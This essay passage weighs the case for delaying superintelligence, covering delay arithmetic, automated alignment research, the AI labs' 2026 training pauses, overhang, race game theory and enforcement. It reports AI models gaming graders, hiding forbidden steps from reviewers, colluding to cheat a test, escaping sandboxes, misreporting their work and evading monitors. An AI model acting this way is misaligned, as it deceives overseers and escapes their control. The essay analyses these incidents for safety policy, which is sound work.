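Carlsmith accepts the structure of Bostrom's argument but disagrees about the length of the delay. He thinks ignoring future people would be "a morally glaring omission", and he applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole. He puts the risk that engineered pandemics, nuclear war or similar threats destroy civilisation at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century without AI, which is a little higher than the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of roughly 6%. For individuals he uses a yearly risk of death of 0.75%, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year.

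With these figures, a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the final risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy to sustain for years, though maybe not for decades. He concludes that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by at least a few years and potentially quite a bit longer. He offers this as an intuition, and it depends on safety research making progress during the delay, which is an empirical question. But the threshold is low enough that, at his background risk for civilisation, cutting the final risk from 20% to 19% in a year gains about ten times what is lost by waiting.

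Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Bostrom comes from the annual death rate they assume, which is 0.75% for Carlsmith and 2.5% for Bostrom. Carlsmith says he has not fully traced the difference, though he thinks Bostrom's figure is too high by enough to matter. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the population. He gets 2.5% by assuming that people have an average of 40 years left and that everyone faces the same risk of death each year, as if a child were as likely to die this year as a 90-year-old. At a constant 2.5%, 22% of the people alive today would die within ten years, compared with 7% at Carlsmith's rate.

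For a delay of a few years, Carlsmith's figure is therefore the better one. Over several decades it becomes too low, because the people alive today will grow old, and a constant death rate of 0.75% a year would give them another 133 years on average. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 8 months with his death rate and more than 11 years with Carlsmith's. The best wait for people alive today is probably between the two, so even the person-affecting case for haste is weaker than it looks in Bostrom's tables.

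Background risk can also change during a delay. If people use safe AI tools to prevent pandemics or treat disease, they can wait longer. Bostrom's example is a medical advance that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, since most people could expect to still be alive. But if AI makes biological weapons easier to build and defences do not keep up, each year of waiting becomes more dangerous. Carlsmith considers this his biggest doubt about a long delay. He adds that some background risk may remain even after a safe superintelligence is built, in which case delay adds less risk than the simple model implies.

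Carlsmith also criticises supporters of a slowdown who would accept a delay even if the final risk were 1% or less, or who would end it only after a formal proof of safety. At some point, another year of delay lowers the final risk by less than the background risk of that year. A sensible exit condition, the stated test for ending a pause, must therefore depend on how fast the final risk is still falling as well as how high it is.

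### When faster growth lowers the total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell find that faster technological progress generally lowers humanity's total risk over the long run, though it may raise the risk in the short run. This seems to count against slowing down at all. In their basic case, the danger in any year depends on how advanced technology is, and they add up the danger over all years to find the total. A civilisation that advances twice as fast spends half as long at each dangerous level. If a dangerous period would last 50 years with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe in each, the total risk is about 9.5%. If faster progress cuts the period to 25 years, the total falls to about 4.9%.

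This works only if the dangerous period ends. If the yearly risk of catastrophe never fell, one would eventually happen at any speed. Aschenbrenner's first version of the paper, from 2020, explains why the risk might fall. As Bostrom summarises it, humanity is passing through a "time of perils" in which people can already build technology that could destroy them but are still too poor to pay for much protection. Growth brings forward the time when they spend more on safety, because as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more.

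The basic result is about state risks, but speed affects step risks differently. Suppose each new level of AI capability brings a fixed chance of catastrophe when someone first reaches it. Doubling the speed then doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. If haste also leaves less time to prepare for each level, the total goes up. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also model a mixture of both kinds of risk, so their work does not imply that every acceleration is safe.

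For AI, their basic result applies to the pandemics and wars that a safe superintelligence could help prevent, and to the yearly danger of living with AI that is powerful enough for criminals to misuse but not good enough to protect people from them. It does not show that reaching superintelligence faster makes loss of control at the transition less likely. That would require growth to also speed up the work that lowers the final risk. General economic growth might do this, since a richer society can afford more safety research, but faster AI development alone would not necessarily do so.

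Some economists model AI as a state risk. In a 2024 paper, Charles Jones supposes that AI raises growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction, and he asks how long society should run it. On that view, switching AI off removes the danger. If the main danger instead lies in the step of building superintelligence, switching AI off only postpones the danger until someone takes that step.

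### The speed of safety work relative to AI

A delay can lower the final risk only if safety work advances further before the transition than it otherwise would have. What matters is therefore the speed of safety work relative to the speed of AI. In Carlsmith's terms, the safety range has to reach superintelligence no later than the capability frontier does. With steady speeds, this happens if

(speed of safety range) / (speed of frontier) ≥ (*L* − *S*) / (*L* − *C*),

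where *L*, *S* and *C* are again the level of superintelligence, the edge of the safety range and the frontier.

Suppose superintelligence lies 100 units beyond today's frontier and the safety range already extends 20 units beyond that frontier. The safety range must then grow by 80 units while the frontier moves 100, so safety work must advance at least 0.8 times as fast as AI. If it advances only half as fast, the safety range will have reached 70 units when the frontier reaches 100, leaving superintelligence 30 units outside it.

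Halving the speed of AI would raise the ratio from 0.5 to 1, which is enough, but only if safety work continues at its old speed. It may slow down too, because safety researchers need strong models to study, computing power for experiments and money that often comes from selling AI. If a slowdown also halves their speed, the ratio remains 0.5 and superintelligence arrives later but just as far outside the safety range. If it slows them by a quarter, the ratio rises to 0.75. That is still too low, but superintelligence would arrive 5 units outside the range instead of 30.

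Doubling the speed of safety work would also raise the ratio to 1, without any delay. Slowing the frontier takes longer, and background risk accumulates in the meantime. If the frontier would reach superintelligence in five years, halving its speed adds another five. By Carlsmith's figures, those extra years carry about a 0.5% chance that civilisation meets some other catastrophe and a nearly 4% chance that an average person dies before the transition. The slowdown would be worth those risks if it brought superintelligence inside the safety range and nobody could find a way to double the speed of safety work instead.

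## Is extra time turned into safer AI?

A delay makes the next model safer only if somebody works on safety during the extra months, with a model worth studying and enough computing power for experiments. They must also find a remedy, the staff who train the next model must adopt it, and somebody must check that it still works in that model.

### From a spare month to a different model

Anthropic divides its alignment staff between researchers who develop methods and data for training its Claude models and researchers who test how the models behave. Developers can use what these researchers learn at several stages of training a new model. They first pretrain the model on a huge collection of text. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks in artificial settings called environments and a grader rewards it for success. Safety researchers can change the pretraining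 data, repair the environments, or make the graders better at spotting bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL, with graders that better detect unsafe behaviour and training that rewards the model for being honest about what it has done.

How soon safety work helps depends on which stage of training it changes. A change to the pretraining data helps only models that have yet to start pretraining, whereas a repaired training environment can help a model already in training. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*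 (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. It lost only three days because staff were looking for this kind of fault and knew what caused it. They had found a similar tendency in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, only late in training.

The supply of researchers also limits what a delay can achieve. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. With extra time, the same researchers could pursue more of these directions, but hiring more researchers would also help and wouldn't require a delay.

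But some work takes a long time no matter how many people do it. Suppose a safety programme has 12 months of steps that must be done in order, plus 24 months of work that people can share out. One team needs 36 months. Four teams need 12 + 24/4 = 18 months and 24 teams need 13, but no number of teams can finish in less than 12. The steps that are hard to share out include long experiments whose results researchers need before they can choose what to try next. For instance, they can't tell whether a change to pretraining has worked until the model is trained enough to test. Delay helps this kind of research most, because money cannot easily replace time.

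### Why the last months may be worth more

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argue that the value of extra time also depends on when it comes. They compare a general slowdown that delays advanced AI by a year with a pause just before a company would have deployed a dangerous system. Such a pause might follow a test that exposed misaligned behaviour. Both the slowdown and the pause give the whole field more time, including for steps that people have to take one after another. Both can also add time when the field has more researchers and understands the problem better. Only the late pause also lets researchers see which architecture and training methods they have to make safe, and gives them capable AI assistants.

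Larsen and his co-authors thought it plausible that a year of research with such assistants would be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year of research at the time they wrote. On that guess, a two-month pause at the end would be worth 10 to 20 months of research at the earlier pace. They did not base the figure on measurements, and it depends on the assistants helping safety research in particular. If the assistants speed up capabilities research just as much, a company has to hold that work back or lose the advantage. They also expected AGI in 5 to 15 years. Companies already use AI assistants in research, so part of what Larsen and his co-authors called the end may have begun.

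### Does alignment research need stronger models?

Some critics of a pause doubt that researchers could do much with the time, because they think researchers learn about alignment only by working with more advanced systems. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, used the field's history to argue this in 2023. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she wrote, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She considers the results poor and says that MIRI, which led the theoretical work, has admitted that its efforts failed. Useful methods came later, with real language models, and included training on human feedback, which turned those models into helpful assistants. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy because no experiment could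 refute them.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker raised a similar objection to *AI 2040* in 2026. He compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why planes crash. When engineers find that metal fatigue made an engine fail, they require inspections and move on to the next problem. They also test in advance and build in redundancy, so they don't have to wait for accidents. But they can't make flying saucers safe before anyone has invented them, and Decker thinks the same is true of AI systems that don't exist yet.

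Scott Alexander, a blogger who defends *AI 2040*, replied with a parable about Decker. Decker falls into Hell, where slow, rather dim demons make him work and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon learns to behave. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, each stronger than they are. They aren't worried about a revolt, because beatings have worked so far and they think they can fix any new problem when it comes up. But a captive who obeys only for fear of punishment has no reason to keep obeying once his masters can't punish him, so they can't infer from his good record what he will do then. Plane inspections don't have this problem, because a plane can't behave well just to pass them.

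The disagreement is therefore about what kind of failure to expect from strong AI. Alexander points to the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on a test. That looks more like joint planning than metal fatigue. But as far as anyone has shown, the agents were trying to score well, not to get free like the captive in the parable, so the incident supports only part of his case.

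Decker's method has a weakness even if AI failures turn out to be ordinary faults. Aviation engineers can learn from a crash because the damage is limited. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the British government's AI Security Institute, point out that alignment lacks such safe feedback. If researchers overestimate the safety of a sufficiently powerful system and release it, they may discover the mistake too late to correct it.

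Supporters of a pause also reply to Belrose that theoretical alignment has received very little effort compared with the rest of AI research, so its poor results so far prove little. MIRI's failure shows that one approach did not work, not that today's practical methods will work on a superintelligence. Some of Belrose's critics think those methods only teach a model to play a nicer character. None of this settles whether theory would do better with more people and money. Supporters argue more persuasively that governments could lift the pause if research stalled, and let capabilities grow slowly from there.

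A pause now would also differ from the period Belrose describes, because researchers would still have today's models, which Amodei thinks offer a great deal to study. Belrose's and Decker's objections are good reasons not to stop too early or stay at one level for decades. They are much weaker objections to a plan that stops at a high level of capability, studies the systems there, and then increases capability one step at a time.

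### Can AI systems do the research?

If AI systems could do much of the safety research, more of it would get done in each month of delay. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested automated researchers on ten known faults. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful.

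For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and kept going for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and another AI system read their code to enforce these rules.

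The score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covered. For each benchmark it was

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

so a model that improved from 60% to 90% had closed three quarters of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scored zero. The evaluation also ruled out methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

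According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. In all ten cases, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

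Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the human figure is an average over six researchers, and Anthropic also reports that the best automated method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents could also pick their best result from around 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The score is a geometric mean, so an idea that fails to improve even one benchmark can score zero.

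The experiment is better evidence that many cheap attempts are valuable than that the agents have superior judgement. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. The agents also stayed close to the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Giving them a human idea to start from made no measurable difference in 30 runs.

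Another test comes closer to what a company would need during a delay. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full process. This is impressive for 60 hours of work, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri, which was also used for the final score, so the result lacks the independent check of the main experiment. Opus 4.8 was also only slightly stronger than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on Epoch's index. At its current rate, the frontier gains two points in less than two months.

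Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step so the reviewer would miss it. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The researchers caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, and they warn that an agent trying harder to hide could manipulate the evaluation.

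The paper's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better because agents can improve a score only where someone has already built a good measure of the fault. A stronger model may have faults that nobody has measured. The authors did not test whether the gains survive long RL training on other tasks. They expect harder failures to show up only when agents work for days at a time. Each experiment would then take days instead of half an hour, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities even with automated researchers. In the earlier example, automation shortens the 24 months of work that teams can share much more than the 12 months of steps that must happen in sequence.

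Bowkis and colleagues focus on the step after the experiments, when somebody has to decide whether the results together show that the next model is safe. No benchmark can settle this, and human judgement about it may be systematically wrong. AIs that do research and are trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. They may also share blind spots, since copies of one model have the same weights and training.

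Shared blind spots can ruin an assessment even if every result is correct. Suppose each of ten tests has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises all the tests and behaves well in them, the chance that it passes all ten is at least 5%. Automated research during a delay could therefore produce a lot of evidence and too much confidence. To prevent that, people would have to spend some of the extra time working out how the results depend on each other.

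### One researcher's estimate of what a lead is worth

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, has roughly estimated how much extra time could reduce the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. Commenting on an earlier essay by Amodei, he put the risk at around 40%. He would lower that to perhaps 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead to spend on greater care. He thinks the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, well spent on safety, but he gives no figure.

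These are one researcher's judgements, not derived from a model or data. The drop from 40% to 20% reflects both the three months and the assumption that a particular company is ahead. The comparison between three months and two or three years is more useful. If "substantially lower" meant 10%, the risk would fall by about four to six percentage points for each extra year. That is several times the largest reduction Carlsmith requires for another year of delay to be worthwhile.

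Greenblatt doubts that a lead in computing power would give a company much extra time. Once AI systems do the research, progress may be so fast that a company could cut the computing power it devotes to capabilities to a fifth or a tenth and still gain little calendar time.

### What companies did with the pauses of 2026

The pauses of 2026 show what companies did when they had extra time. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, in the two August posts cited above, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

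| | What stopped | For how long | What staff did meanwhile | What the company reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, April** | Changes to the environments used in RL | About a month | Rebuilt the training software and the review process | Over 10% of environments had faults and returned only after repair |
| **OpenAI, July and August** | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Isolated research systems, extended monitoring, strengthened alignment training | Astra stayed within its limits in tests where an older model often did not |
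| **Anthropic, August** | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier RL environments | Several weeks for most of the RL environments | Built a system that detects and blocks attempts to leave a test environment | No model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandboxes in recent internal tests |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Set AI agents to attack its research systems | Agents found ways out, which OpenAI closed |

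OpenAI's summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and much of the work went into security and supervision. The company separated risky programs from the internet and from each other, and extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Such measures make an incident less likely and easier to stop, but they do not change what a model would do if nobody were watching. OpenAI says they cannot replace good alignment.

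The pause also held up some safety research. OpenAI had to move its experiments to more secure systems before restarting them, and it sensibly gave safety and alignment work priority in the queue. A pause that stops all research at a lab slows safety work as well as AI progress.

OpenAI reports large improvements in alignment. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for the older model. The first result is evidence of better alignment under the test conditions because it concerns what the model does on its own initiative, while the second concerns misuse by people.

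OpenAI's comparison is poor evidence that the pause worked, because it compares two different models. OpenAI credits the improvement to "several long-running alignment workstreams" that go back to pretraining, and a two-week break in RL cannot have changed how Astra was pretrained. The alignment training that OpenAI added over the summer may have contributed, but the company would have had to test the same model before and after that training to measure how much.

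A perfect score also does not show that Astra is safe. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. A model that misbehaves in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests without a fault. But outside testers at the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

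The next version raised doubts about whether such gains last. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did worse in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking and gave false accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. Mint describes it as a choice between a model that persists with difficult tasks and one that reliably stays within its authority. OpenAI found the problem in testing and acted on it, but the methods that had produced its "most aligned model to date" did not work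 as well on the next one.

Anthropic's freeze in April is a better example of time spent on alignment, though it attracted much less attention. The company had been producing RL environments faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating or contained tasks that a model could solve only by cheating. For about a month, Anthropic allowed no changes to the environments in use while staff tested and repaired them. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

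To see what such environments do, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment gives good reason to think that removing bad environments makes a model better aligned. But it doesn't show how much the freeze achieved, because Anthropic did not train a second model on the environments as they stood in March. The repairs were also incomplete, because human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic thinks the remaining faults may have contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July, in which its models gained access to real computer systems during tests.

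In the same spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Security work suits short pauses because engineers can fix a flaw in days or weeks and test the fix immediately. Finding out why a model deceives people, and whether a remedy still works in the next generation of models, takes longer than any of the 2026 pauses lasted.

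Even the security work was unfinished when OpenAI restarted its largest run in August. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI had said in August that its teams should halt an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, staff responded too slowly even though the new detector worked.

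During the pause that followed, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. The company fixed the flaws they had used, improved its shutdown systems and resumed training on 1 October. It says it found no easy way agents could have reached the internet undetected by its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the models now train without internet access, and that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

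On 22 October the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

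## How can slowing down make the outcome worse?

If nobody uses a delay for safety work, the final risk stays the same and the delay adds some background risk. Some slowdowns could do more harm by making progress happen in one sudden jump or by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Even a slowdown that works as intended may give its enforcers dangerous powers or protect today's leading companies from competition.

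### Progress that piles up

Overhang is unused computing power or ideas that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when the pause ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, explains how this can happen. AI improves partly because researchers find better methods and partly because computers get faster and cheaper. A six-month ban on large training runs might slow the research a little, but it wouldn't slow the improvement in computers. When the ban ended, companies would rush to use the hardware improvements they had missed.

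Suppose the computing power available for training keeps growing about fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in September 2025, and governments cap training runs at their present size for two years. When they lift the cap, the largest run could grow 25-fold (5 × 5) at once. That run would be no larger than if there had been no cap, but without the cap companies would have built a series of intermediate models first, and researchers could have found faults in each one before the next arrived. A single jump could take the most advanced models from well inside the safety range to far outside it.

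Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Under a fixed cap, companies would use these improvements in runs of the permitted size, and AI would keep advancing. To keep capabilities constant, regulators would have to halve the cap every eight months, bringing it to an eighth of its original level after two years. By then, the computing power available would be 200 times what the rules allowed, so a stricter pause leaves a bigger jump when it ends.

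These figures assume that companies keep buying chips as before. They buy chips partly to train larger models, so they would have less reason to buy them under a cap that they expected to last. If the available computing power only doubled each year, the jump after two years would be 4 times instead of 25. Investment would probably not collapse, because companies also need chips to run existing models for their customers, and they could switch those chips to training once the cap was gone. Any estimate of how far investment would fall is a guess, but it would fall least during a short pause with a known end date, when companies have good reason to stock up.

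Regulators could lift a pause gradually, raising the cap on training runs in steps and testing the models at each one, but they may not control how it ends. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing, considers a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves companies free to improve their algorithms and add hardware. Such a ban might fail because someone finds a way to scale up that the rules don't cover, or because weak safeguards look good enough. The public might also decide that supporters of the pause had "cried wolf". Progress could then be much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race could be more intense.

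Overhang is a good argument against brief pauses that end all at once and against bans that let chips accumulate with no plan for releasing them. It has little force against a slowdown in which capabilities keep rising gradually.

### When the careful stop and the careless catch up

The companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause. Astral Codex Ten points out that unless governments can enforce the pause on everyone else, those companies fall behind and nobody benefits. *We're Not Ready* describes an extreme case in which rules that work as an "honor system" drive people who worry about the risks out of AI development altogether, while less worried people race ahead.

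A developer in the lead can stop for as long as its lead lasts, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the best pause by this reasoning would last just under two years. But nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous or how long the lead is. Better algorithms can also make up for a shortage of chips. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause that cuts back research, though AI systems that do research could speed up their improvement.

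Whether a longer pause makes sense depends on what the rival does. In Carlsmith's example, two countries could each build superintelligence. Country A believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds first, 60% if Country B does, and 10% if neither rushes. If A would have won the race but stops alone, it raises the risk from 50% to 60% and lets B shape the future if humanity survives.

Carlsmith puts no numbers on the worlds in which people survive. For illustration, let A value a world that it leads at 1, a world that B leads at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. A's expected results are then:

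| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **A rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35 |

In the table, A does better by rushing only if B rushes. If B holds back, A gets 0.675 by holding back too and only 0.5 by rushing, because a win by rushing comes with an even chance of extinction. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe the AI race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so A would rush even if B held back.

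The game is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag as long as the other stays. Mutual restraint can last in such a game without any punishment, but a race can last too. With the numbers above, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than about 46% likely to do the same. Inspections can help by raising each side's confidence that the other will hold back. Pessimism lowers that confidence, and Carlsmith warns that it can be self-fulfilling, since a government that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race as well.

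This balance breaks down if A thinks there is no risk of extinction. A then expects to get 1 by rushing while B waits, but only 0.75 by waiting too. It would not want a treaty either, because an even race is also worth 0.75 to it, and a race it expects to win is worth more. Trump has publicly dismissed the danger, calling the idea of an AI takeover "a HOAX", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, takes the threat seriously and wants to negotiate a freeze with China on training and releasing new models. According to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, she argues that Americans have more in common with people in China than with AI agents that might control them both.

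Hostility can have the same effect as disbelief. If A values a world led by B at less than about 0.11, and still values a shared world halfway between that and a world led by A, then A does better by rushing even when B waits. The game then becomes a true prisoner's dilemma. For a pause to hold, A must also expect both countries to use the time well. If mutual restraint lowered the risk only to 40%, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, less than the 0.5 from rushing.

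Other assumptions make restraint easier. In the table, only the winner's superintelligence can cause extinction. If both countries built one and the two could fail independently, humanity would have only a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of surviving a race. Even if the survivors then shared the world, A would get 0.15 by joining the race, compared with 0.2 by staying out, so A should hold back whatever B does. Carlsmith mentions this possibility and rejects the assumption that rivals are bound to race, but he doesn't claim that the real game favours restraint.

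If a developer slows down alone for longer than its lead, or under an agreement that nobody checks, careless developers could catch up. That danger is a strong objection to both kinds of slowdown. A slowdown that binds every serious competitor avoids most of the danger and gives A its best result in the table.

### The power to enforce a slowdown

Holding every serious competitor to a slowdown requires someone with the power to enforce it. Carlsmith worries about this concentration of power more than any other way restraint could do more harm than good.

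He is less worried about regulation within one country. America's aviation regulator certifies planes without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve or refuse the next step in development without owning a model. Companies would show their secrets to the regulator and keep competing with each other.

Rival countries have no neutral party to judge whether their AI models are safe. If an international body assessed an American model, its staff would need to know how the model worked, and the American government would assume that some of them were reporting to China. A leak could end America's lead. It could also help secret projects elsewhere, which would shorten the time a pause could last. Countries could avoid this problem by pooling their research in a single project, or one country could become powerful enough to impose limits on the rest. In both cases, whoever enforced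 the slowdown would probably also control the most powerful AI.

A slowdown would also be hard to enforce without extensive surveillance. Governments can find large data centres fairly easily, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips, but research on algorithms is much easier to hide. Carlsmith compares this to the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme, which ran for years despite an international ban that lacked effective verification. To be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving AI, governments would need a surveillance system that he calls "extremely scary". They might also have to threaten cyber attacks or air strikes on illegal data centres, risking war between great powers.

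Supporters of restraint can answer that an unrestrained race also concentrates power, in whichever company or government wins it. This could happen even with perfectly aligned AI. A slowdown might give societies time to prepare better checks and balances. It could even appeal to governments that doubt that misaligned AI is dangerous but fear that a rival will use AI to gain military supremacy. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work transparent, and adding sunset clauses so that their powers don't become permanent.

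These measures would reduce the danger, but better enforcement cannot remove it, because it comes from enforcement itself. Closing a loophole that lets careless developers catch up may require more inspectors, more surveillance or a more credible threat of force. The objection therefore applies even to well-run international slowdowns, and it becomes stronger the longer they last. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years mainly by controlling computing power. Pauses lasting decades would need much closer policing of research. The objection doesn't apply to a company that slows itself down, because no one has to enforce that decision.

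### Protection for the companies in front

A slowdown could also concentrate market power. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, fears that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. The institute develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates, and he estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, expects that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves to a bigger company or close, WKAR reports.

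Bellamy's objection holds only if a limit stops every company at its current level. If a cap stopped only the most advanced models, his institute could catch up in about six months at its present pace. A limit cannot both preserve the leaders' advantage over a company and help that company catch up. But it could preserve their advantage over some competitors while helping others catch up, for example if it applied to small American firms but not Chinese ones.

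Safety rules can protect large companies even without a freeze, because small firms find it harder to pay for lawyers and tests. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

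Weaker competition could lead to higher prices, less choice and more dependence on a few companies. These are real harms, but they don't by themselves make loss of control more likely. Restraint might even be easier with fewer developers, since fewer would have to agree to it.

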